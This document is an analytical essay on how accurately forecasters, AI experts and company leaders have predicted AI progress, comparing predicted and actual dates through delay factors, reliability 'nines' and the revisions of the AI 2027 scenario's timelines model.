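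Todd predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but reports that the best score was already 53% a year earlier. Todd did better on the 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion, which Todd suspects was too optimistic.

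Forecasters also predicted fairly well how much AI would change ordinary life. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Like Todd, most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

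Several groups also started from old information. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a score above 55% on MATH by 2024 at only about 5%, largely because they had missed the news that Minerva had just reached 50%. The AI 2025 respondents used old revenue figures, and the LEAP panelists used a time horizon half as long as the best existing model's. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, starting from half its true value makes the forecast late by one doubling time. That is a reason to move such forecasts earlier by a fixed number of months, and to check the news before forecasting.

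### The errors by group and by size

In this table, "too slow" means that the forecasters expected less progress than happened.

| Forecasters | Tests and task lengths | Mathematical milestones | Revenue | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters and superforecasters | Too slow on most; slightly too fast on altered images | Too slow on the Olympiad | Too slow | Too fast on hydrogen and carbon capture |
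| AI experts | Too slow, usually by less; too fast on games and robotics in 2016 | Too slow, in one survey by 28 years | | Too fast on hydrogen and carbon capture (climate experts) |
| Metaculus users | Too slow up to 2023; too fast on FrontierMath in 2025 | | | Too fast on computing power and paper counts |
| AI 2025 respondents | Close on two tests, too slow on two, too fast on SWE-bench Verified | | Too slow | Too fast on public concern |
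| The public | Too slow on coding and the time horizon | | | |
| Todd | Too slow on FrontierMath and coding; about right on the time horizon | Too slow | Perhaps too fast | |

Expressing these errors as delay factors (actual wait divided by predicted wait) lets us compare them with the planning fallacy. The best score on a test never falls, so someone whose median forecast for the best score in June 2025 is 52% also has June 2025 as their median date for reaching 52%.

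| Forecast | Made in | Expected by | Happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python algorithms | 2016 | about 2026 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| About 50% on MATH | August 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 | 0.2 |
| A major open mathematics problem | December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | December 2025 | end of 2030 | by early 2026 | below 0.1 |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified | around the end of 2024 | December 2025 | later | above 1 |
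| 66% on FrontierMath | early 2025 | December 2025 | by September 2026 | between 1 and 2 |

It would be wrong to average the factors in this table and apply the result to AGI, because the table includes the most dramatic misses and leaves out forecasts that were about right. But multiplying every predicted wait by 1.6, the thesis students' delay factor, would have made the first four forecasts even less accurate and might have improved only the last two.

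### Do benchmarks give a fair sample?

People who write benchmarks want tests that current AI fails but better AI could pass, since a test that no AI will pass for thirty years doesn't help anyone compare models. Organisers of forecasting contests then pick the benchmarks that researchers are talking about, so forecasters answer many questions about abilities that are about to improve and few about, say, robots that can tidy a house. Their forecasts could look too pessimistic even if they judged AI as a whole correctly.

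This has some merit, since scores on new tests have jumped before. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year of publication. Tests can also be easier than they look. The MATH paper reported that computer science students scored between 40% and 90%, but each student had an hour to do 20 problems by hand. Barnett, who had argued for long timelines partly because of the limits of AI's abilities, later looked through the problems and thought many, perhaps most, were routine.

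Selection doesn't explain all of the surprises. MATH's creators didn't expect models to master it soon. They reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Mathematicians chose the Millennium Prize Problems for their difficulty, long before language models existed. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which isn't a benchmark.

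Another objection is that progress on tests may be weak evidence of progress towards AGI. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and quick feedback. AI beat the human baseline on RE-Bench in 2025, but that didn't mean it could automate AI research, in which people coordinate many tasks at once across millions of lines of code. Naam raises the same objection to time horizons, which are much shorter for the messy work inside AI companies than for METR's tasks.

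How much this matters depends on which ability arrives last. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master tidy tasks in 2030 and messy ones in 2034, and AGI requires both. If AI masters the tidy tasks in 2027 instead, the forecast for AGI is still 2034. That date should move earlier only if progress on tidy tasks also speeds up progress on messy ones, for instance by helping engineers build better AI.

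The scored forecasts can't settle that disagreement. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI notes that two forecasters can expect the same test scores and still predict AGI decades apart, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, are an example. The 2022 tournament likewise found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts were and how much long-term risk they expected.

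### How many separate surprises were there?

Multiplying the probabilities that forecasters gave the four AI results in the 2022 tournament makes the results look too unlikely, because they weren't independent. A better language model tends to do better on mathematics, exam questions and reading at the same time. The product is about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and about 1 in 500 for experts. If a single cause could produce all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Even those probabilities are low enough to suggest that something was wrong with the forecasts.

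Counting periods instead of questions gives a more realistic sample. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress in the year to June 2022. They did better the following year, although some still underestimated it. The AI 2025 respondents were close on several tests, and most forecasters again underestimated progress for 2026. Even underestimates in all four periods would be weak evidence of bias on their own, because an unbiased forecaster, as likely to overestimate progress as to underestimate it, would have a 1 in 16 chance of making them. The size of the errors is better evidence, because results shouldn't keep landing in the far tail of unbiased forecasts with sensible ranges.

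In most of these periods, AI also advanced quickly partly because companies were rapidly spending more on computing power and finding better ways to use it. If that growth slows, people who have learned to expect fast progress could all be too optimistic at once, just as many were too pessimistic before.

### Have forecasters already caught up?

Suppose forecasters in 2021 expected AI progress to take twice as long as it did, and have since corrected for this. Halving the times they predict now would correct the same error twice. Anyone who shortens a forecast because of past surprises, or lengthens it to allow for delays, has to check whether the forecast already includes that adjustment.

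Some forecasters clearly learned from their errors. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after one bad year, and predictions for FrontierMath rose sharply after o3. The overestimates for SWE-bench Verified and those from the small Metaculus group may even be overcorrections.

The LEAP panel seems to have changed its views less. In spring 2026, panelists again answered a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months of faster-than-expected progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Small changes would be reasonable if panelists thought test scores had little to do with AI's long-term impact. Their time-horizon forecasts are harder to defend because they were about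 test performance and still matched the old trend.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct by the right amount. In January 2026, she predicted that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added some for the possibility that progress had sped up. By early March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was far too low and raised it to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

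By November, the best models could finish week-long tasks. If a week counts as 40 hours, AI had passed her January median with more than a month to go and reached her 80th percentile, but was still at less than half of her revised figure. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

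## Where has AI taken longer than its developers said?

Most outside forecasters expected AI progress later than it came, but people who run AI companies have more often named dates that were slightly too early. Some of those dates are for their own companies' work, where the planning fallacy should be easiest to see. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months. That is a delay factor of 1 to 3. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is about 1.7, close to the thesis students' 1.6.

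Todd's rule is for short forecasts, so it doesn't show whether to multiply a longer wait or add a constant to it. Extending a wait from six months to 18 triples it, but also adds a year. For a five-year wait, tripling gives 15 years and adding a year gives six.

### Forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks the 90% forecast as missed.

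The prediction came true inside Anthropic a few months late. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* reports that by about January 2026 the creator of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100% of our code", though he may have meant only his own team's code. Taking ten months instead of three to six is a delay factor between 1.7 and 3.3. The software industry as a whole was much further behind. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, guessed at the time that a double-digit percentage of engineers had recently handed most of their coding to agents, which would put AI's share of the industry's code well below 90%.

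Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger also marks this as missed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz agreed that calling 2025 the year of the agent was at least premature, though defensible for coding alone. One explanation for the coding exception, from *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, is that writing software is more structured than ordering plane tickets or negotiating property prices, and that executives will pay more for it.

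Agents did change the output of at least one company the following year. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools. If that is what Altman meant, it took at most 19 months instead of 12, a delay factor of 1.6. But a company that sells agents is not a typical employer, and a forecast that something "may" happen is hard to score as wrong.

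Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". By October 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that he expected AGI that year or the next. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but as of November 2026 Patel found that models lacked basic learning abilities. On a strict reading, the forecast was still unfulfilled after 32 months, compared with a forecast period of 21 months, so its delay factor is already above 1.5.

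AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The site deliberately collects the most loudly promoted predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so its record isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are wrong. The one correct forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company.

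### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both are forecasts of its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

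OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. They count the tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates don't contradict the September announcement, since a human intern also needs help. In the six months before September, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. But someone who imagined an intern that usually finishes a few days' work unaided would say OpenAI missed the target. The company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, and "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate.

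The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate the models' progress. Estimated success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

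OpenAI has also made a forecast that underestimated AI progress. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

| Forecast | Made | Expected by | Came true | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
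| AI writes 90% of code (counting only Anthropic's) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | by January 2026 | at most 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Agents change companies' output | January 2025 | December 2025 | by August 2026, at Anthropic | at most 1.6 |
| AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | December 2025 | not yet, on a strict reading | above 1.5 |
| An automated research intern | autumn 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI's measure | 1 |
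| Significant discoveries | November 2025 | 2028 or later | September 2026 | 0.4 or less |

Apart from the last row, this is roughly what Todd's rule would predict. The forecast that was met on time depended only on a company's own researchers and its own definition. Altman's forecast, and Amodei's if it was about all code, needed other employers to buy agents, trust them and reorganise work around them. The planning fallacy predicts that a company's worst errors will be about its own work. Five forecasts are too few to overturn that, but they suggest that getting other people to use AI caused at least as much delay as building it.

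In September 2026, the target date for the automated researcher was 18 months away, so Todd's rule of a delay factor of 1 to 3 predicts it will arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. If the rule instead means adding up to a year, the latest date is March 2029.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Self-driving cars are the best argument that practical AI takes longer than it looks. Karpathy ran Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and that a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, when he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he still didn't consider it finished, because few cars were in service, they weren't economical, and remote workers sometimes helped them.

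Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine takes about as much work as the one before but raises the percentage by less. In the table, the first nine counts as one unit of work, and the last column assumes that every step must succeed and that failures are independent.

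| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 attempts | Total work | Chance of getting through 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 unit | 0.003% |
| 99% | 100 | 2 units | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3 units | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 4 units | 99% |

Suppose each nine of reliability takes a year. After the first year, 90% of attempts succeed, and a developer who takes this to mean that 90% of the work is done will expect to finish about six weeks later. If the product needs 99.99%, finishing will take three more years. The whole project then takes 4 years instead of 1.1, a delay factor of 3.6. Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.99% takes five to seven and a half years.

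Underestimating how reliable a system must be is a planning error, but it adds a fixed delay, as a higher threshold does for the Automated Coder. For example, if a developer plans for 99% reliability and the system needs 99.9%, the delay is the time it takes to get from 99% to 99.9%.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a nine takes in AI research. A success rate of 23% is odds of about 0.3 to 1, and 46% is about 0.85 to 1, so the odds on 2-to-4-hour tasks rose 2.85-fold in seven months. Each nine after the first multiplies the odds by roughly ten, which at that pace takes about 15 months. Continuing the trend from October 2026 gives these dates:

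| Success rate on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Date, if the odds keep rising at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 90% | February 2028 |
| 99% | June 2029 |
| 99.9% | September 2030 |
| 99.99% | January 2032 |

A line through two points is unreliable, particularly when the mix of tasks changed between them, but the table still illustrates how much the arrival date depends on the reliability required. On that line, an automated researcher that needed only 90% reliability on tasks of this length would arrive in time for OpenAI's March 2028 target, and one that needed 99.99% would be almost four years late.

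### When can someone catch the mistake?

A self-driving car can't undo hitting a pedestrian, but in much of the work that companies want from AI, a person or a computer can reject a bad result before it does any harm. If an AI succeeds 90% of the time, its failures are independent and a perfect checker inspects every result, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Allowing up to four attempts therefore raises the success rate from 90% to 99.99% without any improvement in the model.

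In practice, checkers make mistakes and failures cluster on particular tasks, which limits how much retrying helps. Suppose 90 of every 100 attempts are good, and the checker accepts every good result but also one bad result in ten. It then accepts 90 good results and 1 bad one, so about 1.1% of accepted results are wrong, however many times the AI retries the rejected ones. METR's results for GPT-5 also showed that a model can fail at some tasks on every attempt, and retrying doesn't help with those.

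AI tasks therefore need very different numbers of nines. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can use a model that fails 99 times in 100, since one correct proof is enough. Without such a program, mistakes can get through. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. AI research can also tolerate failures, because a failed experiment usually wastes only computing power and time. Software that handles personal records needs a level of reliability closer to what driving needs. Karpathy gave the example of a security flaw that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and called the possible harm from bad software "almost unbounded".

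Patel suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Putting AI into a new line of work might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much came free, because language models still had many gaps. He did accept Patel's point about cost. Another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car, and he thought anything purely digital was "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He expected law, insurance and public hostility to slow AI down as they had slowed cars. (People have disabled Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on them.)

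Checking agents' work also takes time. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that reading everything their agents produced would take even Anthropic's non-technical employees half of their working week. A study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up. A company with enough spare reviewers can use an unreliable agent years before it would be safe alone, but a company without them has to wait until agents are more reliable.

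### Has Karpathy changed his mind?

In October 2025, Karpathy expected that it would be about a decade before people could use agents as they would an employee or intern. He said agents "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate computers well and couldn't remember what someone taught them. He admitted that the decade was an intuition from 15 years of watching other people's predictions. Fortune reported that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public ones. That would put those timelines at one to two years, which matches Musk's dates but not Altman's expectation that AI would surpass every human in every specialty by 2030.

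The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to AI agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. They still made subtle conceptual errors like those of a hasty junior developer, built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He therefore advised people to watch them "like a hawk".

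In March 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) described Karpathy as trying to find out what else had become possible. He joined Anthropic in May to work on using Claude to speed up the company's own research, according to *« Je rejoins Anthropic »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

Karpathy doesn't give a new date for AGI in these reports. He has reversed his opinion of coding agents, but his ten-year estimate also covered memory and learning on the job, and coding is the kind of work in which an expert can catch mistakes. His experience weakens the analogy with cars in one respect, because agents became useful for serious programming while still making errors that would be intolerable in a driver. The march of nines therefore delayed their independence more than their usefulness. Someone who multiplied every developer's date by five to ten because of self-driving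 cars would have been badly wrong about coding.

### Ability, usefulness and AGI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But headcount tests only Hinton's conclusion about jobs, not his claim about ability. A program could read scans better than a radiologist and still not replace one, since radiologists also talk to other doctors, examine unusual patients and take responsibility for mistakes.

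AI can also be useful before it is fully capable, as coding agents were long before they could match a good engineer at everything. Usefulness depends on how much harm errors do, how hard the work is to check, whether the AI has access to the right files and people, and whether anyone has reorganised the work. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, calls the gap between clean tasks and messy real work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers are trying to measure this gap with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

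How much of this delay belongs in an AGI forecast depends on the definition:

| Milestone | Reliability required | Must people already be using it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | A skilled human's, on each task | No |
| The Automated Coder | Enough for a company to prefer AI to all its human engineers | In effect, inside one company |
| AGI as the LEAP panel's survey defined it | Better than a 90th-percentile professional's on at least 90% of tasks | No, but someone must sell it at a limited price |
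| AI doing most paid work | Whatever employers, customers and regulators will accept | Yes, across the economy |

Reliability belongs in all four, because a pharmacist who gets only 90% of prescriptions right is not skilled. But the human standard varies by task. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, which is why self-driving cars had to be so reliable. Most people write reports and computer programs far less reliably than that. A forecast of when AI will match skilled humans should therefore include the delay Karpathy described for tasks that humans do almost perfectly, and much less of it for other tasks. Delays from insurance, purchasing and habit belong only in forecasts of AI use.

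### Commercial reasons to name an early date

Company leaders could also miss their dates because they never believed them. Karpathy said of the very fast timelines he saw online that "a lot of it is honestly just fundraising", and that some of it was a way of turning attention into money. The Information similarly wrote that executives who are raising money "might need to pitch more aggressive timelines". Flyvbjerg's term for this is strategic misrepresentation, which can happen without any cognitive bias.

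If the planning fallacy explains the early public dates, a company's internal schedule is too early as well, and it hires people and orders chips for a date that it then misses. If the public dates are a sales pitch, the internal schedule is realistic. Outsiders seldom see internal schedules, and the available evidence is ambiguous. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Companies plan their spending around such projections, which suggests honest optimism, but they also show them to investors.

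The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* is slightly better evidence of sincerity. A person can only be surprised by slow progress after expecting it to be faster, and admitting this does little for a fundraising campaign. (The same headline has him promising big leaps ahead, which does rather more.)

Commercial incentives don't always favour early dates. A company that expects to be judged on a target has a reason to choose one it can reach, or to define it loosely, and OpenAI may have done some of both with its research intern target. OpenAI's forecast of significant discoveries "in 2028 and beyond" was much too cautious to be good advertising. Karpathy was running an education company and had no AGI laboratory to finance when he gave his ten-year estimate. He changed his mind about coding agents months before he took the job at Anthropic, so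 the job can't easily explain the change.

Multiplying the wait in a chief executive's announcement by 1 to 3 corrects for an early date, whether the cause is honest optimism or a wish to raise money. Altman's 2030 was about five years away when Fortune reported it, so even tripling the wait gives 2040, a decade before the LEAP experts' median for their own definition of AGI. The cause matters a great deal when applying the same factor to other forecasts. If leaders' dates are early because they are honestly optimistic about their own work, engineers' private plans need a similar correction. If the dates are early because they help to raise money, the correction shouldn't be applied to forecasters such as Cotra or Erdil, who weren't selling anything.

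## Did forecasters who added time for delays become more accurate?

The AI Futures Project publishes both the dates its computer model gives for AI milestones and the dates each author actually believes. The difference is the time each author added or subtracted, so the group's record is useful for checking whether adding time helps. AI hasn't reached any of the main milestones yet, but the evidence up to November 2026 suggests that the extra time made the forecasts less accurate.

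In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were later. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published in April 2025, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

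### The first model and Lifland's extra time

Alongside the scenario, the group published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of 30 copies of every programmer at a company if each copy were as good as the company's best programmer and worked 30 times as fast. One version of the model started from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then about 15 minutes. It extended the trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI to speed up the research. Lifland set the required horizon at tasks that take a person ten years, and another forecaster set it at six weeks.

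The model gave December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave out something important, and other methods also seemed to give later dates. If 2030 means the middle of the year, he lengthened the wait from 44 months to 63, a multiplier of 1.4.

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who had gone through the model's code published a long critique. The main target was an assumption, to which the forecasters gave a little under half of their probability, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

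time = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Here is how long the climb from 15 minutes takes with and without this assumption, counting 2,000 hours as a working year and ignoring any help from AI:

| Required time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
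| 1,000 working years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

If doublings come at a steady pace, making the requirement 100 times higher adds 30 months. If they accelerate, it adds only four months, so the forecasters' disagreement about the requirement hardly mattered. The critic thought the forecasters had far too little evidence to assume acceleration, given how strongly it affects the result. The critic also found that a graph the group had shared did not match the model's predictions.

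Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, agreed to correct the graph and dropped one of their supporting arguments. But they kept the assumption because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. They also thought that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

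### Why did the next model give later dates?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the first model at the end of December. It still extends METR's trend to a required level, but the pace can change along the way. Progress slows if companies can't keep adding computing power and staff as quickly, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a distribution of arrival dates.

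With Lifland's middle estimate for every quantity, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. (A single run like this can differ from the median of all the simulations.) The group traced the five years to four changes:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it becomes a superhuman coder | about 2 years |
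| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | about 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | about 1 year |

The first change corrected two mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns. It assumed that permanently doubling research output would permanently double the rate of progress, even though improvements get harder to find. It also overestimated how much partly capable AI would help. A bug and an optimistic choice of method each caused half of that overestimate.

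Only about 0.6 of the five years came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the group had expected. The rest came from fixing the model or from new guesses about the future. With steady doublings instead of accelerating ones, the old model gave September 2028, and the shift was only 3.25 years. In either case, the later dates mostly reflected errors in the forecasters' calculations, so they are poor evidence that AI development was running late.

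Lifland wrote that he was glad he had added time in April, because 2030 now looked "more right" than December 2028. He repeated this in August 2026. He had added the time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. It did contain some, and fixing them made its dates later. But he was comparing an old forecast with a newer one, which could also be wrong.

He then added time again, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, and moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He thought the new model was better tested and needed less correction, but he also worried that a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Both adjustments added roughly a year and a half, but the multiplier fell from 1.4 to 1.3 because the second forecast started from a longer wait.

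For AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Lifland's median was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy, and he expected these to speed up the last stage. He adjusted each stage for what he thought was missing, rather than adding time to every stage.

Kokotajlo's reasons for adjusting the model roughly cancelled out. His intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away and some private information favored earlier dates, but he also wanted to be cautious, which favored later ones. He kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. The disputed assumption that doublings accelerate mattered far more to his forecast than Lifland's extra year and a half. Switching to steady doublings moved his Automated Coder date five years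 later, to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

### The newspapers' "delay"

In January 2026, several newspapers presented the new model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, with autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence now expected in 2034. Such articles compared an old mode with a new median, and they mistook results based on Lifland's estimates for Kokotajlo's view. The model's website had displayed Lifland's estimates by default, and the group later changed the default.

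The AI Futures Project responded with a history of both authors' median forecasts for AGI, which allows a fair comparison. The group said its medians had moved a year and a half earlier, so that amount was subtracted to get the April 2026 figures.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
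| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Over nine months, Kokotajlo had moved his median later by about two and a half years, and Lifland had moved his by about three and a half. Three months after the articles appeared, both had reversed part of that change.

### How fast is reality moving through *AI 2027*?

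The scenario included dozens of figures that people could check as the months passed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used the results to calculate the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If AI takes nine months to make the progress that the scenario expected in six, its pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, and the delay factor is 1 divided by the pace, or 1.5. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier and rougher check by an outsider, concluded that essentially all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September.

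| Date of check | Result | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (outsider) | about one month behind | about 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 65% of the predicted pace | 1.54 |
| July 2026 | 75% | 1.33 |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | 1.11 to 1.43 |

These delay factors are all lower than the thesis students' 1.6, and some are much lower. Individual predictions varied more. In the scenario, AI improves from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, so it took about six months instead of two.

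The 65% depends heavily on how the results were combined. It comes from averaging within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. In the scenario, coding is automated about 21 months after publication. Dividing by 0.58 makes that 36 months and dividing by 0.84 makes it 25, so the choice of average shifts the date by almost a year.

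Another problem is that the time-horizon result depends on which prediction it is compared with. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the incorrect graph. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began, which made later progress on that measure look slow. A critic noted that the group's own figures put this help at only 17% of the predicted level, and argued that benchmark scores and data centres were raising the average. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were also assessing their own predictions.

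Part of the improvement by August came from changing the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and separated the help AI gives inside companies from the help it gives the public. The least accurate prediction was about the public's concern about AI, which has little to do with how soon AI can write a company's code. The scenario was also wrong that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

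The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that those forecasts were too early. The scenario placed the rapid takeoff to superintelligence in 2027, and the middle of that year was 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff was 2028, or 39 months after publication if he meant the middle of the year. Progress could therefore run at 69% of the scenario's pace (27 ÷ 39) and still match his median. For Lifland's AGI median of 2031, a pace of 36% would be enough.

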